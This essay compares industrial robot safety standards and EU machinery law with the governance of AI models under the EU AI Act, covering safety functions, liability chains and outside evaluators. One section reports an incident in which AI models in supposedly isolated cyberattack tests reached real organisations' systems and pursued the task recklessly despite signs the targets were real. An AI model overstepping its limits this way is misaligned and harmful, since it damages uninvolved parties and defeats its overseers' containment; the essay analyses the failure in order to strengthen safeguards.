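Companies set their own tiers under the Code, and critics see this as its main weakness. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that providers justify criteria they wrote themselves, and that their value judgements pass for technical ones. In her example, OpenAI tested the capabilities of its model GPT-6 Astra and counted refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the tasks. OpenAI disclosed this cautious choice, but its report doesn't identify it as a decision to risk overestimating the model's abilities rather than underestimating them.

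The robot standards involve the same kind of choice, because the committee had to pick a percentile of pain thresholds for its pressure limits. But insurers and manufacturers worked on those limits together, and a single robot maker can't amend them, whereas an AI company sets its own thresholds and can revise them alone. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and xAI had dropped its numerical limits by the end of June. Fixing the criteria in advance, which CSET values, offers limited protection if the company can revise them before the next model. The Code does require companies to record each change and its reasons, and they must send the AI Office the updated framework within five business days.

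Martino Lena thinks it is too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology is moving so fast. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which providers make value judgements, so that each provider would have to explain its decision at each point. This would make the choices easier to compare, but a provider could explain a lax tier clearly and still keep it. Anthropic goes further and writes that third parties should probably determine which developers have to make a case for safety and whether the case is adequate. Outsiders have started to develop their own measures. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in nuclear power, aviation, finance and other high-risk industries.

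The AI Office is also acquiring tests from outside the companies. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organisation, reported in February that the Office had chosen it to develop evaluations of biological threats, as part of a consortium led by the research group FAR.AI. The pool of experts is small, as it was for cobots, so outside checks matter here too. SecureBio also helped xAI write its restricted queries and took part in Zhang's study, and GovAI, which recommends standard reporting, belongs to the same consortium. If the Office ran the same tests on every provider's model, it could compare the results, but it would still need someone other than the providers to decide which result is too dangerous.

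## Stops and speed limits that do not depend on the robot's program

The packing arm is allowed to lower its boxes at 0.20 metres per second only because a safety function enforces that limit. A technician might type 2.0 instead of 0.20 in the packing program, which would multiply the force on a trapped hand by ten, according to the two-mass model. Robot designers therefore assume that the program may be wrong. They put the limits in a separate part of the control system, which stops the arm if it exceeds one of them, whatever the program commands.

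The control system can't enforce a contact limit directly because there is no sensor in the worker's hand. Instead, it monitors what it can measure on the robot's arm, such as speed, position and joint torque, and applies the settings that passed the integrator's tests.

DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017) is a guide to ISO 13849, a widely used standard for safety-related controls on machinery. It divides a safety function into detection, processing and switching. For a speed limit, sensors at the joints measure the motion, a safety controller compares the speed with the limit, and switches cut power to the motors if the arm moves too fast, all without using the packing program.

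### How often a safety function may fail

Safety controls can fail, so the designer has to decide how reliable they must be. Under ISO 13849, the required reliability depends on how badly the machine could hurt someone, how often and how long people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. The result is a required performance level, from a to e. Each level covers a range of average rates of dangerous failure, meaning failures that stop the control from protecting people. The rates below come from IDEC, a maker of industrial switches and controls, and the examples come from IBF Solutions.

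| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Years of continuous running per failure | Default in the 2025 robot standards for |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 | – |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 | Most safety functions of Class I robots |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 | Emergency stop |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 | Protective stop, reduced speed |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 | – |

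These intervals are much shorter for a whole fleet. A thousand robots that each run 4,000 hours a year run 4 million hours in total, so at level d a given safety function would fail dangerously somewhere in the fleet between 0.4 and 4 times a year. Such a failure hurts someone only if the function is needed before anyone notices that it has failed.

Designers reach the higher levels with good components, regular self-tests and redundancy. DGUV describes five standard designs, called categories. In category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function, which usually means two channels. Each channel works out the arm's speed with its own sensors and processors, and either channel can stop the arm. If their results disagree, the control system treats this as a fault and stops the arm.

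Suppose that one channel fails dangerously once in 30 years of running, or about 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. Alone, it would reach only level b. Now add a second, independent channel and a self-test every 24 hours that finds any fault. The function is lost only if both channels fail between two tests, which happens at a rate of about

(3.8 × 10⁻⁶)² × 24 ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

or once in more than 300,000 years. Nobody should believe that figure, because some faults disable both channels at once. If one fault in fifty does so, the rate rises to about 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, some 200 times higher. Shared causes then account for nearly all the remaining risk, and a third channel with the same weakness would hardly help. DGUV's examples of shared causes are contamination, overheating and short circuits. ISO 13849 handles them with a points system, in which a design in category 2, 3 or 4 must score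 at least 65 out of 100 for countermeasures.

The failure rates cover only random hardware faults. A mistake in the safety software is present in every copy from the first day, so the standard relies on careful development and testing to prevent such mistakes, with stricter measures at higher performance levels. A performance level is therefore of little use for judging an AI model, because the model's errors come from its training rather than from worn parts. The same problem applies to safety functions that use machine learning.

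DGUV adds that safety controls reduce risk only if the designer defined the safety function correctly. In the packing cell, a level d function that reliably enforces a limit of 2.0 metres per second would protect nobody, because that limit is too high.

### From a few required functions to more than twenty

The 2011 robot standard set one level of reliability for safety-related controls, performance level d with a category 3 design, but required few safety functions. The 2025 edition of Part 1 requires more than twenty. Nelson Shea says much of the new edition spells out what careful readers could infer from the old one, which lets buyers compare manufacturers on the same basis. She also expected every robot manufacturer, including her own company, to have new requirements left to meet before the old edition is withdrawn, probably in spring 2027.

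Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* covers three kinds of stop. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button. A protective device, such as a light curtain, triggers a protective stop. A normal stop ends ordinary work, for instance at the end of a shift. The standard also covers functions that monitor speed, keep the arm out of certain areas, check that a halted robot stays still, or prevent it from restarting by itself.

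Two other functions limit the time and the distance the robot needs to stop. In the earlier example of speed and separation monitoring, a robot that braked in 0.3 seconds had to begin stopping 89 centimetres from the person. With a heavier load it might need 0.5 seconds, and the distance would grow to 131 centimetres. A limit on stopping time prevents this by making the robot move more slowly whenever it could not otherwise stop within the limit.

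The emergency stop has a lower default level than the protective stop, probably because workers rely on protective stops all day, each time they step through a light curtain, but use the emergency stop only after something else has gone wrong. IBF Solutions explains that a designer may depart from the default levels but must then carry out and document a more thorough risk assessment.

The new edition also relaxed the old rule on design. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), from KEBA, which sells safety controls, describes a draft that accepted alternatives to category 3. One was a calculated rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 258 years. The paper asks whether this would lead to robots with single-channel safety controls. Losing the second channel would matter if the calculation were wrong, because the calculation depends on failure data for each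 component, and a second channel also protects against faults missing from that data.

Nelson Shea reports that manufacturers must now tell integrators how to apply the speed limit to the combined motion of a robot and its moving base. If an arm moves towards a worker at 0.2 metres per second while a rail carries its base in the same direction at the same speed, the gripper approaches the worker at 0.4 metres per second. The gripper could therefore exceed the limit while the arm's own speed stays within it. She calls the requirement a "head scratcher" for manufacturers, but the worker needs protection from the gripper's total speed.

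### When stopping is not safe

Safety functions need a safe state, a condition that the machine can reach even after a fault and in which it can't hurt anyone. For an arm bolted to a bench, this is usually standing still with the brakes on. But a stopped arm may keep pressing on a trapped hand, and a gripper that loses power may drop its load. A normal stop also has to be safe with regard to the load, as IBF Solutions notes in its explanation of such stops.

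The right response also depends on what the robot is doing. In *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020) studied a cell at a British company where an operator, a robot arm and a spot welder work on the same parts. Two sensors triggered an emergency stop if someone came too close. The researchers modelled the work as states with probabilities of moving between them, and used software to search for a controller that met the safety requirements with the least disruption.

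The controller's response depends on where the operator and the arm are. If the operator enters the outer area, it switches off the welder and makes the robot keep its distance. If the operator reaches the shared workbench while the arm is elsewhere, the arm may still bring a part over, but with limited force. If both are at the bench, the arm stops until the operator leaves. This keeps production going, and people have less reason to bypass a safeguard that rarely interrupts them. But the controller has more states than a plain emergency stop, and each needs checking.

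Robots that balance on legs cannot use the simplest safe state, power off, because they fall over without power. A humanoid robot modelled as a rigid rod 1.7 metres tall with a mass of 60 kilograms releases about 500 joules as it topples, roughly 50 times the energy of the packing arm at 1.36 metres per second. Its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second, or 28 times the 0.25 metres per second allowed as reduced speed for industrial robots. An emergency stop that only cut the power could make the robot fall on the person who pressed the button.

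Such a robot could instead crouch or sit down before switching off, but this requires power and a working balance controller. The balance software then becomes part of the safety function, which removes much of the separation between safety functions and motion software that protects people from a bolted-down arm. A simple circuit can cut power to that arm even if all its motion software has failed.

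According to the original proposal to ISO for a standard on these robots, existing rules leave them out because the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots doesn't apply in factories. The new project, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether on legs or wheels. By June 2026, it had reached the stage where the committee reviews a draft. A second part, on integrating such robots into applications, is to follow.

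Work on the standard began in July 2025 and should take three years, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), so it should be published around mid-2028. DIN lists a parallel European project that started on 9 January 2026. Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the drafting, says the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. That makes sense while designs are still changing, but the standard will need clear pass-or-fail tests for falling robots. For now, companies that already use these machines have to work out a safe state without a dedicated standard.

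### When a robot loses its authorisation

Software increasingly determines what each robot is authorised to do. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, asks what an industrial robot should do if someone withdraws its authorisation halfway through a task. This differs from a fault because nothing has broken, and the robot's action may be safe even though it is no longer authorised.

A robot might be carrying a hot casting to a cooling rack when its permission ends. Stopping at once would leave the casting hanging over the walkway, but continuing to the rack would mean acting without permission for several more seconds. Gill-Lakhowal proposes approving in advance how the robot will exit each stage of the task. Existing industrial standards for packaging machines and batch processes may already define such exits, but a firm should check that they cover every stage. It should also withdraw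 permission at random moments in testing and compare what the robot does with the approved plan.

He also wants firms to record how quickly a withdrawal reaches the motors and who approved the exit. The delay matters because one slow system along the way can hold up an instruction to stop. A safety function should still take priority over any exit plan, so if a person steps under the hot casting, the robot must protect that person first.

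AI agents face the same problem. An agent that loses access while moving a customer database may leave half the records in the old system and half in the new one. Ending the process is then a poor safe state, so the deployer needs a way to undo the transfer or finish it under supervision. A chatbot answering a question, however, can stop mid-sentence with little harm.

### Limits outside an AI model

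With an AI agent, the model takes the place of the robot's task program. It selects the next action, and nobody can rule out that it will select a bad one. A robot engineer would put firm limits where the model can't change them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* draws much the same distinction between controls on the agent's surroundings, which limit what it can reach, and training and classifiers, which influence only what it tends to do.

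Several simple limits on an AI agent work whether or not the model understands or accepts them. An agent with permission to read a folder but not to write to it can't delete the files there, provided the operating system enforces the permission. A prepaid account with €500 in it caps what the agent can spend. A firewall can block every network address except those on a list, and a timer can end the task after an hour. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes how a company can run an agent's tools inside its own network and under its own controls, so the company can set limits that suit its workplace.

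Approval by a person is a weaker safeguard. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. It then added a boundary, enforced by the operating system, that let the agent write files only in its workspace and blocked network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84%, which leaves users more attention for the remaining ones but doesn't prove that the agent became safer.

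When an agent controls equipment, its limits can be physical quantities. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives the example of an agent that runs a water treatment plant. The agent's authorisation should specify the permitted reservoir levels and a maximum pressure, rather than give broad permission to "manage water systems". It should also require the agent to call a person for anything outside those limits.

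Anthropic is testing the Model Hardware Standard, a shared way to connect AI agents to laboratory and factory machines. Universal Robots had early access and plans to support the standard. The connecting software gives the agent a file describing the device and the safety limits that will apply. This should help the agent avoid mistakes, but telling it about a limit doesn't enforce the limit. A robot arm should keep its existing safety functions underneath this software, with settings the agent can't alter.

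*What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, quotes the researcher Robey, who says that shutting down at predefined limits was often enough when engineers could anticipate most risks. He says robots with AI need further layers of protection because they react to many more kinds of input. He is probably right, but a speed limit is just as useful when a language model chooses the movement, because it caps the force of a blow whether or not the integrator foresaw the cause.

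The content of an answer has no equivalent cap. Limiting an answer's length doesn't limit its harm the way limiting a robot's speed limits the force of an impact. One wrong figure for a drug dose can kill a patient, and a correct figure can help a nurse or someone planning a poisoning. Classifiers can block many dangerous answers, but they have to interpret meaning and sometimes make mistakes. Anthropic reports that a classifier for its coding agent stops about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. That is useful, but a robot's protective stop would not pass validation if it missed one person in six.

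External limits therefore work better for AI agents than for AI systems that only give advice. They also restrict only what they measure. An agent that can't spend money may still send a damaging email, and if the deployer also blocks email, the agent may no longer be able to do its job. Robot integrators face a similar choice when a robot running at a safe speed is too slow to be worth paying for.

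### The test environments that were connected to the internet

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed failures in one of these external limits. The company was testing its models' skill at cyberattacks in environments that contained fictional targets and were supposed to have no internet connection. It had switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do, which made the isolation of the test environment especially important.

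Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the isolation was missing because a misconfiguration had left an internet connection open. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the environments, knew the connection was open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

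In July, after OpenAI disclosed a breach of its own, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the cases in six of them. Someone who read a random thousand of the records would have had only about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, that it had missed in its first search. The runs in the four incidents each lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, so anyone watching would have had time to intervene.

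Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had concluded that the models had also behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that their targets were real and pursued the task recklessly. The later assessment is more convincing because it rests on further experiments as well as the models' stated reasoning. But the case for checking the boundary is the same under either assessment, because the boundary was meant to hold even if a model misjudged its situation. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

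The statement in the prompt, like a speed written in a robot's task program, described a limit without enforcing it. The actual limit depended on settings in an environment that one company had built and another relied on, and nobody had checked those settings in place before the tests began. Trying to open an ordinary web page from the test machines would probably have revealed the internet connection within seconds. The integrator of the packing cell does a similar check by measuring the force inside the carton instead of relying on the arm's manual.

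Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company now says testers should verify the environment's isolation before every evaluation, and it has added monitoring that can end a run in progress. Checking each time is sensible because environments change between tests. A more capable model may also get through a boundary that held for its predecessor, whereas a robot arm does not search for ways around its speed limit.

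Anthropic has asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to these practices. The practices are still an arrangement between companies, whereas an integrator can validate a robot cell against a published standard.

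## A robot arm sold unfinished: who answers for what

When two companies each supply part of a system, as Anthropic and Irregular did with the test environments, each may assume the other has checked how the parts fit together. EU machinery law reduces this risk by making each firm sign for its own part. The arm in the packing cell goes from its manufacturer to the integrator and then to the employer, with prescribed documents at each handover.

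Until 19 January 2027, these documents follow the European Union's Machinery Directive, *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006). From 20 January they follow its replacement, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The Regulation originally gave 14 January, but the EU corrected the date in July 2023. According to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the two laws never apply at the same time, so a firm can't choose between them. The division of duties barely changes, but the Regulation spells out much more of what the arm's manufacturer must tell the integrator.

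### What the manufacturer signs

The manufacturer sells the arm as partly completed machinery, or "almost machinery" in the Directive's words, so it does not yet carry a CE mark under machinery law, as HSENI, Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator, explains in *Declaration of Incorporation*. Instead, the manufacturer gives the integrator a declaration of incorporation and assembly instructions.

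In the declaration of incorporation, the manufacturer states which essential safety requirements the arm already meets. It also states that nobody may put the arm into service until the finished machine has its own declaration of conformity. The Directive requires that second statement only "where appropriate", but the Regulation omits this qualification.

The Directive requires only that the assembly instructions describe the conditions under which an integrator can safely build the arm into a machine. The Regulation lists fourteen items to include where they apply. These include the essential characteristics of the tools an integrator may fit, the arm's mass, a safe way to clear a blockage, and warnings about misuse that experience has shown might occur.

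The manufacturer keeps the rest of its documentation, including the risk assessment, drawings and test results, for at least ten years. Authorities can demand it, along with the source code of the safety software if they need that to check compliance. The integrator has no such right under the Regulation, so it works with a component it can't fully inspect, much like a firm that builds a product on someone else's AI model.

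Under the Regulation, a manufacturer that draws up the declaration of incorporation assumes responsibility for the arm's compliance, except with requirements that "can only be fulfilled at the time of the incorporation". In the packing cell, the manufacturer is responsible for making sure the speed limit works reliably. The integrator is responsible for setting it to 0.20 metres per second, rounding the gripper's fingers and keeping the arm away from people's heads. This division is useful for any component with many uses, because it gives the manufacturer every duty that it can fulfil without knowing how the component will be used.

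### What the integrator signs

The conveyor in the packing cell may arrive as a complete machine with its own CE mark, while the arm comes with its declaration of incorporation. Neither covers the risk of a hand being caught between the two. When machines work together as an integral whole, machinery law treats them as one new machine, and the Regulation requires the risk assessment to include the risks from their interaction.

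The integrator compiles a technical file containing its risk assessment, protective measures and test reports, and the arm's declaration and assembly instructions. It signs the declaration of conformity "on its sole responsibility", affixes the CE mark and gives the employer the instructions for use. Despite that wording, the arm's manufacturer keeps its own duties, and it may also have breached them if the cell hurts someone because the speed limit failed.

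The Regulation also stops a seller from avoiding the declaration by delivering the arm, gripper and conveyor ready for use, leaving out only the packing program and calling the result unfinished. Its new definition of machinery includes an assembly that lacks only the software for the specific application its manufacturer foresaw.

A factory that buys a bare arm and builds the cell itself takes on all of the integrator's duties, as it does under the robot standard. Both laws count a firm that makes a machine for its own use as the manufacturer, so the factory must assess the cell, compile the file and sign the declaration even though it will never sell the cell. This keeps factories from escaping the duties by building for themselves, but it relies heavily on their honesty. A factory that builds its own cell may have nobody to ask for the declaration until an inspector visits or someone gets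 hurt, whereas an outside integrator's customer will ask for it before paying.

A robot's manufacturer can also be its integrator. Sanneman, Fourie and Shah interviewed four robot manufacturers for *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020), and the two largest were also well-known integrators. Such a firm knows both the arm's controls and the cell, so less information is lost between manufacturing and integration, but no second company checks the arm independently.

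### What remains for the employer

The Machinery Regulation leaves the protection of people who use machines to the member states. Other EU legislation, notably a 2009 directive on work equipment, requires employers to train workers and maintain the equipment. Where safety depends on how a machine is positioned or connected to other machines, employers must also have it inspected after installation.

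In the packing cell, the employer has to show new workers where they may put their hands, replace the rubber pad before it hardens, and stop anyone from raising the speed limit to catch up on a late order. It can do this only if the integrator has passed on the tested speeds, the expected contacts and the remaining risks. The Regulation's definition of instructions for use covers this information, since the instructions must explain what precautions to take and how to keep the machine safe throughout its lifetime. The integrator's declaration also depends on the employer, because the essential requirements apply to machinery that its owner has "properly installed and maintained".

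### The American arrangement

The United States has no CE mark or declaration of incorporation. Its counterpart to ISO 10218 is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, which *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* (van der Hoeven, 2025) describes as an adaptation of both parts of the 2025 ISO standard. American manufacturers and integrators therefore have almost the same technical guidance as European ones. Part 2 has grown from 72 pages to 223, which suggests how much of the work falls to the integrator.

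The American standard is voluntary. Federal workplace law puts the main duty on the employer, who must keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. An inspector can use an industry standard as evidence that a hazard was recognised, and a buyer can make the standard binding by writing it into the purchase contract. But the contact limits guard against pain and slight injury, which are far less serious than the harm federal law describes. So an American worker whose robot regularly hits a little too hard probably has weaker legal protection than a European worker, even if both robots' makers followed the same standard.

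American standards cover the user's side more thoroughly, at least for mobile robots. The R15.08 series has one part for manufacturers of industrial mobile robots and one for integrators. *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (Automation World, September 2026) reported the third and last part, R15.08-3, which covers users' responsibilities for safe daily operation. ISO 10218 has no equivalent part for users of fixed arms. A separate part for users makes particular sense for mobile robots, because a pallet left in an aisle changes where the robot can drive and stop.

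### The same chain for an AI model

Suppose a software company uses a general-purpose model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells the tool to a supermarket chain. The model provider corresponds roughly to the arm's manufacturer, the software company to the integrator, and the supermarket to the employer. The AI Act classifies tools for selecting applicants as high-risk, so from December 2027 the software company will have to assess its tool, sign an EU declaration of conformity and affix the CE mark.

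The model provider has duties too. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that a model counts as placed on the EU market when a system that uses it is placed there. Under *Article 53*, published by the European Commission, the model provider must give downstream firms enough information to meet their own obligations. *Annex XII*, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, lists the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant to perform, the kinds of system it suits, the acceptable use policies, and how the model interacts with other software.

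The list does not include the results of the provider's own evaluations. Those go in separate documents, which the provider must give to the AI Office and national authorities on request. Many providers publish some results anyway. But the Act protects trade secrets in the information given to downstream firms, so the software company may learn what the model is for without learning how it performed in a particular safety test.

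The Act also has no equivalent of the declaration of incorporation. The model provider does not have to tell the software company which requirements for high-risk systems the model already meets, so the company can't easily see what work remains. A machinery declaration also carries the name and signature of a responsible person. For models with systemic risk, the Code of Practice requires providers to divide risk oversight, ownership, support and assurance among their own staff and managers. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this division as the part of the commitment that most needs clarifying.

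Suppliers have more obligations once their product goes into a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 25*, as amended in July 2026, requires a written agreement between the provider of the high-risk system and each supplier of its components, specifying the information, technical access and other help the system's provider needs to comply. The amendment explicitly added AI models to the list of components, so the software company's model provider clearly must sign such an agreement.

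The article does not settle how a small company gets useful terms from a very large supplier. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contracts, which would help. A company can also complain if a provider breaches its duties under Articles 53 to 55, such as the duty to supply documentation. The European Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially but does not accept anonymous ones (*Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). A start-up whose only product runs on one company's model may hesitate to complain about that company.

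Article 53 exempts providers of free and open models without systemic risk from the documentation duties, whereas machinery law applies in full to an arm that its maker gives away. The exemption makes some sense because a firm that can download a model can test it more freely than one that can only send it requests. But Article 25 exempts free tools "other than general-purpose AI models" from the written agreement. Read literally, it requires the maker of a free model to sign an agreement with every firm that builds a high-risk system on it, including firms it has never heard of.

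### When the user becomes the provider

The supermarket could also configure a general office assistant to rank its applicants, without the software company. Under Article 25, a firm that changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties, so the supermarket would be in the same position as the factory that builds its own robot cell. A firm also takes over these duties if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, unless a contract allocates them differently.

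A company can get into this position by accident much more easily with AI. A factory that buys an arm, a gripper and a conveyor knows that it is building a machine, but a supermarket's personnel manager who types instructions into an office assistant may not realise that the supermarket has taken on a manufacturer's duties.

The assistant's original provider must then help. Since the July amendment, this help must include, where relevant, adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing and validation. On access, this is better than the machinery rules, which don't give the integrator a general right to access for testing, although an integrator hardly needs one because it has the arm in its workshop.

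However, the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The exception is understandable, since a company that never wanted its assistant to judge job applicants shouldn't have to support that use. But the prohibition takes only a sentence in the terms of use, and a cautious lawyer will add it to every product. Firms that ignore the terms then get no help, though they may be the ones that most need a warning about failure modes. An arm's manufacturer can also prohibit certain uses, but it must supply assembly instructions to every buyer.

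If the supermarket buys the finished recruitment tool instead, it is a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions, monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. The supermarket must also tell its workers if it uses such a system on them, and tell applicants when the tool plays a part in decisions about them.

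| Step | Robot arm in the EU | AI model in a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| From maker to builder | Declaration of incorporation and assembly instructions | Information on capabilities and limitations; help set out in a written agreement |
| From builder to user | Declaration of conformity, CE mark and instructions | Declaration of conformity, CE mark and instructions |
| During use | Training, maintenance and supervision | Human oversight, monitoring and logs |
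| From user back to builder | No reporting duty in machinery law | Reports of risks and serious incidents |

The AI Act does better in the last row. It requires deployers to inform the provider and the authorities about risks and incidents, whereas the Machinery Regulation doesn't require an employer to tell the integrator that a cobot repeatedly bruises people. Most of the last column doesn't apply to AI systems outside the high-risk category.

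### What a downstream firm can test

The integrator of the packing cell can't read the arm's source code, but it can find out what the code does in practice by measuring forces. The software company can test its recruitment tool in much the same way, by feeding in pairs of applications that differ only in whether the name is a man's or a woman's and comparing the rankings. The supermarket can repeat the test with its own vacancies. The comparison with the integrator works well for harms of this kind, because they arise in the use that the two companies control and neither company needs access to the inside of the model to test for them.

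It works badly for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen. The model provider's safeguards block the relevant questions, its terms of use usually prohibit asking them, and a company that makes recruitment software employs no virologists. In the laboratory trial with novices, Hong and colleagues used models without their usual safety classifiers, which an ordinary customer can't switch off. The software company may still need to know about these abilities, because anyone who can type free text into its tool might get the underlying model to use them.

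A defect in a model can also spread further and faster than a mistake in one robot cell. If an integrator leaves a sharp edge on a gripper, the people at that bench are at risk. Robot arms of the same type can share a software fault, but the manufacturer often has to update them site by site. A provider that hosts its model centrally can expose every customer to a flawed update at once, and can also correct the flaw for all of them at once.

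Rare defects are especially hard for downstream firms to find. Suppose a model gives a dangerously wrong answer once in 10,000 requests, and 1,000 firms each try 300 similar requests before launching a product. Each firm has only about a 3% chance of seeing the defect. About 30 firms will see it, but each can easily dismiss a single strange answer as a fluke. Someone who collected all 30 reports would recognise a pattern, and the model provider is best placed to collect them.

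### Upstream or downstream

There are good reasons to keep many duties with the model provider. It can test once for a defect that a thousand customers would otherwise have to look for separately, and it is often the only firm able to fix what it finds. According to the European Commission's *Recital 101*, the Act gives model providers duties because one model may form the basis for many downstream systems, whose providers need to understand it well. Small firms have little power to negotiate for the information this requires, so a legal duty gives them what they could not obtain by contract.

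The argument for placing duties with whoever knows the use is just as practical. If the arm's manufacturer had to answer for every contact, it would have to assume that the arm might hit someone in the face, and slow it to about 0.13 metres per second. Even that speed would not protect people if an integrator fitted a knife. A model provider that had to answer for every use might likewise stop its model from discussing drug doses with anyone, including nurses who use it through a hospital's secure system, where the hospital can check who is asking but the provider can't.

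Making the model provider responsible for everything would also give the downstream firm less reason to be careful. A software company that can blame the provider for every bad ranking has little incentive to test its tool on realistic applications.

The best division of responsibility is therefore close to the one in machinery law. The model provider should answer for abilities and defects that it can find without knowing how the model will be used, and the downstream firm should answer for the risks that its own use creates. The AI Act broadly follows this division, but too little information passes between the two. Downstream firms can't run the most important tests on the model themselves, so the law should entitle them to a usable summary of the results.

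Real supply chains make this harder to apply. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes fine-tuners, who train an existing model further for a particular purpose, from the firms that build it into a product. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that AI supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act suggest. The recruitment tool might use a model from one company, fine-tuned by another, with a search service from a third. A robot cell can have just as many suppliers, but one integrator always answers for the whole cell. The AI Act also requires someone to answer for the whole of a high-risk system, but it has no such requirement for the many products outside that category.

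### Who checks from outside

Under both the Directive and the Regulation, the integrators of most robot cells check their own work. Reports from paid test institutes are useful evidence for the technical file, but they don't replace the integrator's declaration.

Machinery law requires an outside body to assess some other products, and its safeguards are relevant to AI. The manufacturer chooses and pays the body, which could encourage lenient judgements. But only bodies that a member state has notified can do this work. The manufacturer must declare in writing that it has not made the same application to another body, and a body that refuses a certificate must inform the others. These rules stop a manufacturer from quietly trying one body after another until one approves its machine. Under one of the procedures, the body may also visit the manufacturer unannounced and test products there.

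The AI Office is working on rules for outside evaluators of models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published its response to their comments in October. The Office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. They should know the field they are testing, such as biology or cybersecurity, and the provider should have no managerial, financial or operational influence over them. The experts asked for clearer criteria on financial and managerial independence, and the Office says its views may still change.

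A score suits a young field better than the yes-or-no status of a notified body, because few organisations would meet a strict standard in every respect. But an evaluator with excellent biologists could get a respectable average even if it depended heavily on one AI company for money, so the Office should set a minimum for independence that expertise cannot offset.

Meanwhile, two companies have made their own arrangements with outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of the non-profit evaluator METR access similar to that of its employees, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced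 agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

This is much deeper access than a cobot maker usually gives a test institute. It suits AI evaluation because an evaluator who sees only a model's answers may miss how the company trained it or which safeguards were switched on, whereas a force sensor can test a robot arm from outside. But the comparison with bank examiners goes too far, because an examiner has legal powers and stays whether or not the bank likes the findings, while METR's staff are at Anthropic under an agreement with the company. Working so closely with a company's employees may also make it harder to stay free of its operational influence, which is one of the AI Office's criteria. METR's presence in both arrangements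 suggests that few organisations can do this work yet.

These evaluators examine models and the companies that make them, not the recruitment tool. The Act generally lets the provider of such a tool assess it without an outside body, so the software company signs alone, like the integrator of the packing cell. But most of the standards that should describe how to test the tool are still unfinished. The company could hire a specialist laboratory, as some integrators do for force measurements. A public score for evaluators would help the company choose one if the AI Office extended the scoring system from models to finished products.

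## A new gripper, a new prompt: changes made on site

Some months after the integrator signed off the packing cell, the tea company wins an order for catering packs. The employer's technician replaces the gripper with a larger one that lifts several boxes at once. The gripper and its load now weigh 7 kilograms instead of 2. The arm itself is unchanged, so its manufacturer's declaration of incorporation still holds. But the readings in the technical file were taken with the old gripper.

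### What the new gripper changes

The heavier load raises the arm's effective mass from 11 to 16 kilograms. The formula from the original calculation then gives a new permitted speed for a blow to the chest:

μ = 1 / (1/40 + 1/16) = 11.4 kg, so v = 280 / √(11.4 × 25,000) ≈ 0.52 m/s

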